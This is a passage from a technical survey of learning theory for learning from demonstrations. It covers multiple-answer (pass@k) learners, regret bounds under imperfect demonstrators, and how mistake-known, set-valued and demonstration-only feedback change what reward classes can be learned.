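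*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that, in general, a learner that returns one answer cannot avoid the slower term, but returning two or more answers removes it. Pour and colleagues object to how Joshi and colleagues define regret when demonstrations can be wrong.

### The debt to Syed and Schapire

The method closely resembles one from 2007, which Joshi and colleagues learned about while preparing their paper. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire studied a learner that watches an expert make a series of decisions and tries to do as well without seeing the reward. They assumed the reward is a weighted average of known features, with unknown weights.

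They treated this as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the feature weights that make that policy look worst compared with the expert. In each round, their algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. It returns a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

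This kind of learner can do better than the expert. For example, if the expert sometimes gives an answer that is wrong under every possible reward, the learner can avoid that answer and beat the expert whichever reward is true. An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng tried to match the expert's average features, so it also reproduced the expert's weaknesses.

To apply the 2007 method to prompts and answers, we can define one feature for each candidate reward. Joshi and colleagues believe that it would then achieve an error of order √(log(|𝓡|/δ)/m), again with no dependence on the number of acceptable answers. Their own algorithm is simpler, and its error falls faster when demonstrators are good. It updates the weights after each example and never returns to that example, whereas the 2007 method makes repeated passes through the data to estimate each new policy's performance under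 every candidate reward.

They also compare their learner with a 2025 method by Antoine Moulin and colleagues that weights policies instead of rewards. They estimate that that method's error shrinks only with the fourth root of m and grows with the logarithm of the number of possible responses. For language models, that logarithm can grow in proportion to the length of the response.

### Returning several answers

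Joshi and colleagues extend the learner to pass@k, where only one of its k answers has to be acceptable. Each training prompt still comes with one correct answer.

The learner chooses its k answers one at a time. The first is the response with the highest total weight, as before. For each later answer, the learner counts only the rewards that accept none of the answers chosen so far. This makes the answers complement each other, whereas independent samples might all be the same. After seeing the demonstration, the learner sets the weight of every reward that rejects the demonstration to 0. If a reward accepts the demonstration but none of the k answers, the learner multiplies that reward's weight by k + 1.

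The total weight still never rises. Let u be the weight of the rewards that accept the demonstration but none of the answers. Multiplying this weight by k + 1 adds k × u to the total. At each of the k steps, the learner could have chosen the demonstration but chose a response with at least as much uncounted weight. Each answer therefore accounts for at least u of new weight from rewards that reject the demonstration. The learner removes these rewards, which lowers the total by at least k × u.

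With optimal demonstrations, the true reward's weight grows by a factor of k + 1 on each mistake, so the learner makes at most log_{k+1} |𝓡| mistakes. For a million rewards, the limit is 19 with one answer, 6 with nine answers and 3 with 99. On new prompts, the error is of order

(log_{k+1} |𝓡| + log(1/δ)) / m.

This mistake bound is the best possible in general. Suppose each prompt has k + 1 possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, and the class contains every assignment of correct answers to prompts. Any list of k answers to a new prompt omits one answer, which may be the correct one.

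### Obstacles to using the learner

A direct implementation of the learner is impractical for anything like a modern reward model. The learner needs a weight for every reward in the class, and a reward model with only ten 32-bit parameters has up to 2³²⁰ possible settings, far more than any computer could store. The learner must also find the response with the highest total weight among all possible texts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that simplified versions might be practical, but they do not develop one and report no experiments.

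Counting parameters also gives weak guarantees for large models. For a reward model with a billion 32-bit parameters, log₂ |𝓡| can be as large as 32 billion, so the mistake bound is useless unless there are many more than 32 billion demonstrations. Pour and colleagues extend the mistake bound to infinite classes, and *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) adapts the doubling rule to rewards with continuous parameters.

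The choice of reward class is also unresolved. Pretraining a language model produces a policy, and Joshi and colleagues ask how to turn the knowledge in that policy into a class of rewards. Until there is a way to do this, maximum likelihood has a practical advantage because it can start directly from the pretrained model.

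## Several answers when demonstrators are imperfect

Joshi and colleagues showed that a learner needs fewer demonstrations if it may return k answers, assuming the demonstrator is always right. They left open whether extra answers help when demonstrations can be wrong. Chakraborty and Ma prove that extra answers help even more in that case. The number of demonstrations needed can grow as 1/ε² with one answer, but grows only as 1/ε with two or more, however poor the demonstrator is.

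The rest of the setting is unchanged. Regret is now the demonstrator's average reward minus the average reward of the best of the learner's k answers. With binary rewards, this is the share of prompts on which the demonstrator's single answer is acceptable, minus the share on which at least one of the learner's k answers is acceptable. Regret is negative when the learner does better than the demonstrator.

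Low regret is a good result only if the demonstrator is good. With ε = 0.05, the learner's list must contain an acceptable answer on at least 55% of prompts if the demonstrator is right 60% of the time, but on only 5% of prompts if the demonstrator is right 10% of the time.

### Returning both answers instead of choosing

Suppose there is one prompt with two possible answers, A and B, exactly one of which is acceptable. The demonstrator gives the acceptable one with probability ½ + 2ε, which is 60% when ε = 0.05.

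A learner that returns one answer must be right at least 55% of the time. Guessing is right only 50% of the time, so the learner must find out which answer the demonstrator favours. The share of A's in m demonstrations varies by chance by about 0.5/√m. This variation has to be small compared with the bias of 2ε, so m must be of order 1/ε². Picking the right answer with 95% confidence takes about 65 demonstrations when ε = 0.05 and about 6,800 when ε = 0.005.

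A learner with two answers returns both A and B. One of them is always acceptable, so it needs no demonstrations at all.

Most prompts have more possible answers than the list has places, but small biases still stop mattering. If there is a third possible answer, C, and the learner returns two, a random pair includes the acceptable answer two thirds of the time. The demonstrator does better only if it gives the acceptable answer more than two thirds of the time, in which case a few demonstrations are enough to identify that answer.

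A rough calculation suggests why the general rate is 1/ε. Let p be the chance that the demonstrator is right on a prompt. Two independent answers from the demonstrator would include an acceptable one with probability

1 − (1 − p)² = p + p(1 − p),

so the second answer adds p(1 − p). Estimating the demonstrator's behaviour from m demonstrations causes an error of about √(p(1 − p)/m). The error is larger than the gain only if p(1 − p) is below 1/m, and in that case the error is itself below 1/m. The net loss is therefore at most about 1/m.

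Chakraborty and Ma describe what remains as a coverage problem, in which the learner loses reward on possibilities that never appeared in the training data. A prompt with probability q is missing from all m examples with probability (1 − q)^m. Its expected contribution to the loss is at most q × (1 − q)^m, which never exceeds about 0.37/m.

### Someone still has to pick

The comparison gives the learner k attempts and the demonstrator one, and it leaves the user to make the hard choice among the learner's answers. In the example with A and B, a user who cannot tell which answer is correct and picks one at random is right 50% of the time, worse than the demonstrator's 60%. Joshi and colleagues suggest returning several answers when users want to choose for themselves, as in writing assistance, or when checking an answer is easier than finding one.

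*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how much an unreliable checker can reduce accuracy. A model with about one billion parameters answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. At least one answer was correct for 77.2% of the questions, so a perfect checker would reach that accuracy. When the experimenters flipped 10% of the checker's verdicts at random, accuracy fell to 53.1%, and when they flipped 30%, it fell to 28.7%. Majority voting reached 45.5%, and a single answer reached 20.9%.

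Short lists are less exposed to this problem. Iyengar proves that when N answers are sampled independently, a checker's false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times the average rate at which it passes unacceptable answers. If that rate is 1%, the loss is at most two percentage points for two answers and 32 points for 32 answers. Chakraborty and Ma leave the analysis of an imperfect checker to future work.

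The fast rate also depends on giving the demonstrator only one answer. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves a parallel result for list learning. The usual proof of a slow rate fails when a list is compared with the best single classifier, because the list can include several plausible labels. The slow rate returns when a list of k labels is compared with the best combination of k classifiers, unless that combination makes almost no errors. In the paper's construction, each difficult input has k + 1 plausible labels and the best list omits the one that is slightly less common than the others, so the learner must again detect a small bias.

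### The greedy learner

Chakraborty and Ma combine the two methods that Joshi and colleagues used separately, greedy selection for k answers and gentle weight changes for imperfect demonstrators. The learner again starts every weight at 1 and picks each answer to satisfy as much as possible of the weight that its earlier answers left unsatisfied. The new part is the update after each demonstration. For binary rewards and k of at least 2, the learner changes only these weights:

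- It multiplies by 1 + k/4 the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstration but none of the k answers.
- It multiplies by ¾ the weight of every reward that accepts at least one of the k answers but rejects the demonstration.

No weight reaches zero, so a wrong demonstration cannot eliminate the true reward. Suppose there are three rewards, where the first accepts only A, the second only B and the third only C, and the third is the true reward. With k = 2 and ties broken alphabetically, the learner first returns A and B. A demonstration of C changes the weights to 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5, so the next list is C and A. If the demonstrator then gives B by mistake, the weights become about 0.56, 1.13 and 1.13. The true reward has lost a quarter of its weight, but the next list, B and C, still contains the acceptable answer.

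The total weight never rises. Let u be the weight of the rewards that accept the demonstration but none of the answers. The increases add (k/4) × u. By the same argument as for optimal demonstrators, greedy selection ensures that rewards accepting some answer but rejecting the demonstration have a total weight of at least k × u. The decreases remove a quarter of this weight, which is at least the (k/4) × u that the increases add.

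No single weight can therefore exceed |𝓡|. The true reward gains a factor of 1 + k/4 whenever only the demonstrator is right, and loses a quarter of its weight whenever only the learner is. Since 1 + k/4 is at least 3/2, a gain more than makes up for a loss, and the demonstrator's lead over the learner, in prompts answered acceptably, is at most

ln |𝓡| / ln(1 + k/4).

With a million candidate rewards, the lead is at most 34 prompts for two answers per prompt and 8 for sixteen, no matter how many prompts arrive or how often the demonstrator is wrong.

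This argument fails with one answer. Greedy selection then guarantees only that the weight available for removal is at least u, so the learner cannot raise weights by a larger fraction than it lowers them. If the true reward's weight rises by a quarter on one prompt and falls by a quarter on another, it ends at 1.25 × 0.75, or about 94%, of its starting value. Each such pair of prompts lowers the true reward's weight even though it leaves the two sides level. With two answers, the rise is a half and the fall is still a quarter, so the pair multiplies the weight by 1.5 × 0.75, or about 1.13.

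For graded rewards, the learner also divides the scale from 0 to 1 into L equal levels and keeps a separate weight for each combination of reward and level. An answer counts as acceptable at a level if its reward reaches that level. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/L per prompt, and setting L = m keeps the total rounding error over training to at most 1.

### How many demonstrations are enough

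For new prompts, the learned policy again uses a randomly chosen stage of training, and it returns that stage's whole list. Ordinary concentration inequalities would bring back an error of order 1/√m here. Chakraborty and Ma avoid this by bounding the average of an exponential of the regret, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

(3 ln |𝓡| / ln k + 3 ln(1/δ) + 1) / m.

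For a million rewards, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and k = 2, the three terms in the numerator are about 59.8, 9.0 and 1. Dividing their sum by ε gives a requirement of 1,396 demonstrations. With k = 16, the first term falls to 14.9 and 499 demonstrations are enough. Joshi and colleagues' bound for one answer and an arbitrary demonstrator requires more than a million demonstrations. Most of that difference comes from the constants in the two proofs, since changing 1/ε² to 1/ε accounts for only a factor of 20.

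A matching lower bound shows that the growth with 1/ε, ln |𝓡|/ln k and ln(1/δ) is unavoidable, even when the demonstrator is always right. The proof uses several rare prompts, each with 2k possible answers, only one of them correct, and the class contains a reward for every combination of correct answers. On a prompt missing from the training data, a list of k answers includes the correct one at most half the time. For a class of fixed size, longer lists mean fewer prompts to learn about. A class of 1,048,576 rewards covers ten prompts when k = 2, since 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, but only four when k = 16, since 32⁴ is the same number.

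The term ln(1/δ) comes from the chance that one rare but important prompt never appears in training, and a longer list does not reduce that chance.

The two bounds grow in the same way, but for a million rewards, k = 2, ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 41 demonstrations and the upper bound is 13,957.

For a single answer, Chakraborty and Ma prove that the slow rate is unavoidable. Let D again be an upper bound on the demonstrator's average shortfall. Suppose the A-or-B prompt appears with probability D, and the demonstrator favours the acceptable answer to it by 2ε/D. Detecting this bias takes on the order of (D/ε)² examples of that prompt, and therefore D/ε² examples in total. With two or more answers, the bound no longer depends on D.

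A second construction shows how the number of demonstrations needed depends on the size of the reward class. Each reward accepts A or B according to its own pattern across many prompts, and the demonstrator slightly favours the true reward's pattern. Any one policy can match the demonstrator for at most (D/2ε)² of these rewards. With D = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 2,500 rewards in a class of a million, so the learner has to rule out nearly all the rewards from very weak evidence. When the class is large enough compared with D/ε, the number of demonstrations needed grows as D × ln |𝓡| / ε².

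The upper bound for k answers assumes that the learner can search all possible responses exactly and choose answers that complement each other. It is not known whether k independent samples from one policy can achieve the same rate, or whether the result extends to infinite reward classes. Dewasurendra covers imperfect demonstrators and continuous classes, but only for single answers. In a small test of that method on film ratings, the demonstrator was shown ten films at a time and picked the one that a user had rated highest. The true reward was a model fitted to all the ratings, so the demonstrator was sometimes wrong. Over 256 choices, the learner's total shortfall averaged 3.5 and the demonstrator's 14.8.

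### Satisfying every reward at once

The guarantees given so far for k answers use what Chakraborty and Ma call standard evaluation, which fixes one true reward before training. Robust evaluation requires a single policy to match the demonstrator under every reward in the class. A designer might want this when several rewards plausibly describe good behaviour and there is no reason to favour one.

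In the two-answer example, suppose the demonstrator gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the class contains one reward that accepts only A and another that accepts only B. With ε = 0.05, a policy that returns one answer must give A at least 55% of the time and B at least 35%. It must therefore match the demonstrator's proportions to within five percentage points, which again requires on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. A policy that returns both answers satisfies both rewards without any data.

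The same learner therefore still achieves the change from 1/ε² to 1/ε, but it needs more demonstrations. Under standard evaluation, the learner can fail on a different 5% of training sets for each reward, so with a million rewards it might fail for at least one on almost every training set. Limiting the failure probability for each reward to δ/|𝓡| prevents this, but replaces ln(1/δ) in the bound with ln(|𝓡|/δ), which does not shrink as k grows. The table gives the number of demonstrations for a million rewards with ε = δ = 0.05.

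| k | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluation | 1,396 | 798 | 499 | 350 |
| Robust evaluation | 2,225 | 1,627 | 1,328 | 1,179 |

However large k is, the robust bound stays above 1,000.

A better proof cannot always remove the extra term. Chakraborty and Ma construct a class in which the prompts come in groups of k. Each reward singles out one prompt in every group, accepts only one of 2k answers to it, and accepts any answer to the others. Under standard evaluation, the singled-out prompts are fixed in advance, and the training data can miss some of the others without harm. Under robust evaluation, the policy must also satisfy the rewards that single out whichever prompts the data missed, so the learner has to see nearly every prompt in each group.

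Seeing all k equally rare prompts takes about ln k times as many examples as seeing a particular one, because the last few prompts take longest to appear. This factor cancels the division by ln k, so the number of demonstrations grows as ln |𝓡|/ε for every k.

The proof applies only when ε is much smaller than 1/k. For k = 16, ε must be below about 0.00016. At ordinary accuracies such as ε = 0.05, longer lists might still reduce the amount of data needed, and the exact dependence on k is unknown.

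## How the kind of feedback changes what can be learned

The learners in the last two sections see one correct answer to each training prompt and never find out whether their own answers were right. Training could also tell them whether they were right, or show them every acceptable answer. For some classes this extra information only reduces the number of examples needed, but for others learning is impossible without it. In most of the results below, the learner writes its own answer to each new prompt instead of choosing from a pool of candidates.

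### Three kinds of feedback in the online setting

Pour and colleagues compare three kinds of feedback when prompts arrive one at a time. The learner answers each prompt and then receives one of the following:

- Mistake-unknown feedback is one acceptable answer, fixed before the learner responds.
- Mistake-known feedback is one acceptable answer, plus whether the learner's own answer was acceptable.
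- Set-valued feedback is the whole acceptable set.

Written training examples give mistake-unknown feedback. If users also mark a model's replies as good or bad, the feedback is mistake-known. Pour and colleagues leave out feedback that only tells the learner whether it was right, because an adversary could then make the learner fail on the same prompt until it had tried nearly every possible answer.

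*Online Learning with Set-valued Feedback* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) introduced set-valued feedback, with ranking as one motivation. A system that orders documents may learn only which ones were relevant, and any order that puts those first is then correct.

Choosing answers at random can make an unlearnable problem learnable when prompts have several correct answers, but not when every prompt has only one. For example, suppose the answers are whole numbers, and all but one are acceptable in each round. If the learner makes no random choices, an adversary can predict its answer and rule it out every time. A learner that picks at random from the numbers 1 to T expects at most one mistake over T rounds.

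This difference disappears if there is a fixed number p such that, whenever a collection of acceptable sets has no answer in common, some p or fewer of those sets also have no answer in common. If every acceptable set has at most ℓ answers, p = ℓ + 1 works. The number p also matters for learning from demonstrations.

### Counting mistakes with a tree

For each kind of feedback, Pour and colleagues define a dimension that equals the number of mistakes the best non-random learner makes in the worst case, assuming the true reward is in the class. The definition represents a game between the learner and an adversary as a tree, where each node is a prompt and each branch is an answer the learner might give, together with the adversary's feedback.

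With mistake-known or set-valued feedback, the dimension is the largest depth d for which the adversary has a winning tree. In such a tree, every path from top to bottom has a reward in the class that agrees with all the feedback on the path but rejects all d of the learner's answers. The adversary can force d mistakes by following the tree.

For each possible answer, the best learner calculates how large the dimension of the remaining rewards could be if that answer were wrong. It gives the answer that makes this number smallest, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

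Mistake-unknown feedback doesn't show whether an answer was a mistake, so the learner keeps a separate count for each reward of how many of its answers would have been mistakes if that reward were true. Joshi and colleagues' learner holds the same counts in its weights, since it doubles a reward's weight with each such mistake. The tree also changes. Each path only has to produce d mistakes in total, and may be longer than d.

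All three dimensions are zero in the same case, when every prompt has an answer that all the rewards accept. For a finite class, none of them exceeds log₂ |𝓡|, the mistake bound for demonstrations.

### When no reward in the class is right

In the agnostic case, the acceptable sets need not match those of any reward in the class. Pour and colleagues define regret as the number of unacceptable answers the learner gives, minus the number of rounds in which the best reward's acceptable set differs from the true one. Every demonstration is still acceptable.

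A class of three rewards illustrates the effect of feedback. One prompt has three possible answers, and the rewards accept {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2}. If the same reward is true in every round, demonstrations are enough, because the learner can keep repeating the first answer it sees and make at most one mistake.

If the true set can change from round to round, an adversary can hide the changes by drawing each demonstration at random from the three answers. The demonstrations then carry no information, so the learner's answers cannot depend on the true sets. On average, some answer makes up at least a third of the learner's answers. If that answer is 1, the adversary makes the true set {1} whenever the demonstration is 1, and {2, 3} otherwise. Answering 1 is then wrong two thirds of the time, and any other answer is wrong one third of the time.

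Over 900 rounds, the learner therefore averages at least 300 × 2/3 + 600 × 1/3 = 400 mistakes. The reward that accepts {2, 3} differs from the true set in about 300 rounds, so regret is at least 400 − 300 = 100. Over T rounds, regret is at least T/9, so the average regret per round never falls below 1/9, however large T is.

With set-valued feedback, expected regret on the same class is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, for any number of rounds. The learner gives every reward a starting weight of 1 and picks each answer with probability proportional to the total weight of the rewards that accept it. If the answer is unacceptable, the learner doubles the weight of every reward whose set of acceptable answers exactly matched the true set, and if the answer is acceptable, it halves the weight of every reward whose set did not match.

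A reward's weight is therefore 2 raised to the power of the learner's regret against that reward. Suppose all three weights are 1 and the true set is {1, 2}. The learner answers 3 with probability 1/3, which adds 1 to the total weight. Otherwise its answer is acceptable and the total falls by 1, so the expected change is −1/3. For this class the expected total never rises above its starting value of 3, which gives the bound of log₂ 3.

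Regret can stay constant because the standard for rewards is stricter than the standard for the learner. If the true set is {1}, the reward that accepts {1, 2} counts as wrong, but a learner that answers 1 is right. Pour and colleagues prove a regret bound of log₂ |𝓡| for any finite class in which the acceptable sets overlap enough. For any two rewards and any prompt, the number of answers that only the second accepts must be at most half the number that the first accepts. Rewards that accept a single answer fail this condition wherever they disagree, and in single-answer problems regret must grow at least as fast as √T.

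The table compares the kinds of feedback. D is the dimension for the feedback in that row, and V is the number of possible answers.

| Feedback | Regret on the three-reward class | Regret on classes of dimension D |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake-unknown | at least T/9 | can grow in proportion to T |
| Mistake-known | at most of order √(T log T) | at most of order √(D × V × T log T) |
| Set-valued | at most log₂ 3 | at most of order √(D × T log T) |

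If regret grows as √T, the average regret per round falls tenfold between 10,000 rounds and a million.

To get the mistake-known bound, Pour and colleagues simulate many copies of the best realizable learner, one for every set of at most D rounds. Each copy learns only from the rounds in its set and assumes that it made a mistake in all of them. One copy makes at most D more mistakes than the best reward. The bound depends on V because the actual learner only finds out whether the answer it gave was acceptable, so it has to find a good copy by trial and error. If it instead sees the whole set of acceptable answers, it can score every copy in every round, and the bound no longer depends on V.

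### What the learner should be compared with

According to Pour and colleagues, when no reward accepts every demonstration, Joshi and colleagues measure regret against the reward that accepts the most. Pour and colleagues object that such a reward may also accept many wrong answers. In the extreme case, a reward that accepts everything agrees with every demonstration, and no learner can have positive regret against it. Pour and colleagues instead check the learner's answers against the actual acceptable sets.

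The objection matters most when the true reward is outside the class. Joshi and colleagues' bound holds for every reward in the class, so if the class contains the true reward, the bound limits the learner's real mistakes even when some demonstrations are wrong. Pour and colleagues study the case in which the demonstrations are always right but the class may not contain the true reward.

Their comparison counts a reward as right only if it accepts exactly the acceptable answers. They also considered a more lenient rule, which only requires that every answer the reward accepts be acceptable, but demonstrations can be useless under that rule. Suppose one reward accepts only 1 and another accepts only 2. One of these two answers is acceptable for every prompt, and the other never is. The only other acceptable answer is a random number from 3 to 100, and the demonstration is always that number.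 One of the rewards is never wrong, but the demonstrations don't show which, so the learner is wrong at least half the time on average.

*Partial Feedback Online Learning* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also studies learning from demonstrations alone, with hypotheses that each give one answer per prompt. It proves that regret can grow in proportion to T even with only two hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis always answers 0, the other always answers 1, and the demonstrations are coin flips. One of the two answers is always acceptable, and the other is acceptable only when demonstrated. The learner cannot tell which is which, so it is wrong a quarter of the time on average, while the hypothesis that always gives the acceptable answer is never wrong.

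Any finite class becomes learnable if the acceptable answers to each prompt are exactly the ones given by some fixed group of hypotheses. In Shao and colleagues' example, the acceptable labels for a photograph are the names of its largest object, its nearest object and its most central object.

### Learning from random prompts

A learner that would do well on random prompts can fail when an adversary chooses every prompt. Suppose each prompt is a summary, and the learner must say whether it is within an unknown length limit. If length can take any value, the adversary can always choose a length that the earlier answers leave undecided and make the learner wrong every time. With random summaries, 93 examples were enough for the learner to do well.

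A finite online dimension is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for learning from random prompts. Pour and colleagues show that on the order of (D + ln(1/(εδ)))/ε demonstrations are enough, even for infinite classes, where D is the mistake-unknown dimension.

Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues find exact conditions for learning from random prompts when no prompt has more than ℓ acceptable answers. They compare learning from full sets of acceptable answers, from demonstrations, and from yes-or-no feedback, where the learner proposes one answer to each training prompt and finds out only whether it is acceptable. Wrong proposals during training are not penalized, because only errors on new prompts count.

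When the number of possible answers is finite, the same classes are learnable from full acceptable sets as from yes-or-no feedback. A generalized Natarajan dimension determines which classes these are. It is the largest number of prompts for which we can give each prompt a list of acceptable sets with no answer in common, such that the class contains a reward for every way of picking one set from each list. If every possible acceptable set contains the answer 1, no such lists exist and the dimension is 0.

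For example, suppose each prompt is a point along a road and the acceptable answer is the nearest of five shops, whose positions are unknown. If two shops are equally near, both answers are acceptable. The dimension is 4, the same as without ties.

Yes-or-no feedback can require more training prompts. In the bounds of Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, it adds a factor equal to the number of possible answers, because a random proposal tests any particular answer only occasionally.

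### A class that demonstrations cannot settle

Learning from demonstrations can be impossible for a class of rewards that is easy to learn from either of the other kinds of feedback. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues show this with an example that has infinitely many prompts and three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3. One reward accepts 2 and 3 on every prompt. Each of the others accepts 1 and either 2 or 3 on each prompt, and the class includes every pattern of these choices across prompts.

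The learner can find out whether 1 is acceptable by seeing one full set of acceptable responses, or by proposing 1 and getting a yes-or-no answer. It can then answer every new prompt without a mistake by giving 1 if 1 is acceptable and 2 if not.

If a demonstrator never answers 1, the demonstrations may not show whether 1 is acceptable. Suppose they are a random mix of 2s and 3s. They fit a reward that accepts both 2 and 3 just as well as one that accepts, for each prompt, 1 and whichever answer the demonstrator gave. The table shows how often each answer is wrong on a new prompt. The last column assumes a one-in-three chance that 1 is unacceptable.

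| Learner's answer | Wrong if 1 is acceptable | Wrong if 1 is unacceptable | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 33% |

With a million equally likely prompts and 1,000 demonstrations, at least 99.9% of prompts are missing from the training data, so the average error is about 33% whatever the learner does. Joshi and colleagues' result for finite classes does not help, because each extra prompt doubles the number of patterns and so increases log₂ |𝓡| by about one.

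The gap is just as wide in the online setting. With mistake-known feedback, the learner can answer 1 until its first mistake and 2 from then on. With demonstrations alone, the adversary can use a new prompt each time and demonstrate 3 whenever the learner answers 2, and 2 whenever it answers 3. Answering 1 is a mistake if the true reward accepts 2 and 3, and answering 2 or 3 is a mistake if it accepts 1 and the demonstrated answer. So at least half of the learner's answers are mistakes under one of these two rewards, however long the game lasts.

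### Why demonstrations depend on intersections

The intersection of several rewards accepts only the answers that all of them accept. If a demonstrator gives only such answers, the demonstrations fit all of those rewards. The learner cannot tell which reward is the true one, so it has to find such answers too.

In the three-answer example, the reward that accepts 2 and 3 and any one of the other rewards have exactly one accepted answer in common on each prompt. That answer is either 2 or 3, and it can vary across prompts in any pattern. Finding it on a new prompt is an ordinary classification problem with nothing to learn from.

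Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues prove that, in the realizable case, a reward class is learnable from demonstrations if and only if the class of all intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its rewards is learnable from full sets.

Groups of ℓ + 1 are enough because if a collection of sets, each with at most ℓ answers, has no answer common to all of them, then some ℓ + 1 or fewer of those sets also have no common answer. We can find them by taking any one set and, for each of its answers, adding a set that lacks that answer. For ℓ = 2, groups of two are not always enough, since any two of the sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} share an answer but all three do not.

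Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues show that the condition is sufficient by constructing a learner. It uses the demonstrations on half the training prompts to discard rewards so that conflicts are rare among those that remain. A conflict is a prompt on which ℓ + 1 of the remaining rewards have no common acceptable answer. The learner then answers at random, with probabilities that keep its average error low under every remaining reward.

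This is possible because conflicts are rare. Suppose that on some prompt, every answer is unacceptable under at least a share ν of the remaining rewards. If we draw ℓ + 1 of those rewards at random, at most ℓ answers are acceptable under the first. We can match each of these with a different one of the other rewards, under which it is unacceptable with probability at least ν. The rewards therefore conflict with probability at least ν^ℓ. If any ℓ + 1 remaining rewards conflict on at most a share θ of prompts, the learner can keep its average error at or below θ^(1/ℓ).

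Reaching an error of ε therefore requires making conflicts as rare as ε^ℓ, which takes on the order of ε^(−ℓ) demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dimension of the intersection class. With ε = 0.1, ε^(−ℓ) is 100 for ℓ = 2 and 100,000 for ℓ = 5.

### A class that needs that many demonstrations

For some classes the exponent ℓ is unavoidable. With ℓ = 2, the construction by Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues uses the cells of an n × n grid as prompts, with two possible answers, 1 and 2. Each cell has a preferred answer, which is always acceptable, and the preferred answers can form any pattern across the grid. The other answer is also acceptable, except that in one secret column 1 is acceptable only if preferred, and in one secret row 2 is acceptable only if preferred.

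The demonstrator always gives the preferred answer, which carries no information about the secret row or column. Suppose the preferred answers and the secret row and column are all chosen at random. On a cell that the learner has not seen, answering 1 is wrong if the cell is in the secret column and its preferred answer is 2, which has probability 1/(2n). Answering 2 is wrong with the same probability.

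With n = 10, the error on unseen cells is 5%. Lowering the average error to 2.5% requires seeing half of the 100 cells, which takes about 69 random demonstrations. With n = 100, the error on unseen cells is 0.5%, and lowering the average error to 0.25% takes about 6,900 demonstrations. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many demonstrations.

Full sets are much more efficient here. A cell whose only acceptable answer is 2 must be in the secret column, and on average one appears after about 2n examples (20 for n = 10 and 200 for n = 100). From then on, the learner can answer 2 in that column and 1 everywhere else. It can be wrong only in the cell where the secret row and column cross.

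Some classes with the same dimension need only about 1/ε demonstrations. Pour and colleagues' bound also implies that any class with the slower rate has an infinite mistake-unknown dimension.

The general bound is useless for language models because it grows with ε^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of acceptable answers, and a proof can have a huge number of acceptable wordings. With 1,000 acceptable answers and ε = 0.1, ε^(−ℓ) is 10^1,000. Joshi and colleagues' bound does not depend on ℓ, but it requires a finite reward class.

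Free text also has infinitely many possible responses, and a finite generalized Natarajan dimension is not enough for learning in that case. An empty intersection can also be a poor sign of difficulty. Suppose a prompt has a thousand possible acceptable sets with no answer common to all of them, but all except one contain the answer 1. Answering 1 is then wrong for only one set. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues therefore define a packed dimension, based on finding many separate conflicts of at most ℓ + 1 sets each. It determines which classes are learnable from full sets, while the rule about intersections still holds for demonstrations.

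### Demonstrations when the class may be wrong

When the feedback is the full set of acceptable answers, any class that is learnable in the realizable case is also learnable in the agnostic case. The same is true of yes-or-no feedback if the number of possible answers is finite. It is not true of demonstrations, because a demonstrated answer may be the only acceptable one or one of many. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues use the same exact-match comparison as Pour and colleagues, so the best reward depends on whether there are other acceptable answers.

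In an example with one prompt and two rewards, one reward accepts only response 1 and the other accepts responses 2 and 3. Of the demonstrations, 40% are response 1, 30% are response 2 and 30% are response 3. The set of acceptable responses might be {1} in 40% of cases and {2, 3} in the rest, or the demonstrated response might always be the only acceptable one. The table gives the error rates in both situations.

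| | True sets are {1} and {2, 3} | Only the demonstrated answer is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Learner always answers 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Learner always answers 2 | 40% | 70% |
| Best reward | 40% | 60% |

A learner that always gives answer 1 may fall 20 percentage points short of the best possible reward, and one that always gives answer 2 may fall 10 points short. Even the best random mixture of answers falls about 7 points short in one of the two situations, and more demonstrations do not reduce this gap.

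To rule out this problem, the class of rewards must be locally compatible, meaning that if one reward accepts only one answer to a prompt, every reward that accepts several answers to that prompt must accept that one too. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues prove that local compatibility is necessary for agnostic learning from demonstrations.

A finite dimension is also sufficient if the class contains two rewards that each accept exactly one answer on every prompt and never accept the same one. Every prompt then has at least two answers that are the sole choice of some reward. On any prompt where some reward accepts several answers, the learner can limit itself to these sole choices, because every reward that accepts several answers there accepts all the sole choices.

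Pour and colleagues' three-reward class contains no such pair and is not learnable in the agnostic case. For every learner, some distribution makes its expected error at least 1/9 higher than that of the best reward.

### Without a limit on acceptable answers

All these characterizations assume a fixed limit ℓ on the number of acceptable answers. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues prove that without such a limit, no dimension with finite witnesses is finite for exactly the learnable classes, whether the learner sees full sets of acceptable answers or demonstrations.

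A dimension has finite witnesses if its value for a class is the largest value it takes on any finite subset of the class, or infinity if those values have no upper bound. For example, eight rewards, one for each way of labeling three prompt–response pairs, are enough to show that a class has VC dimension at least 3.

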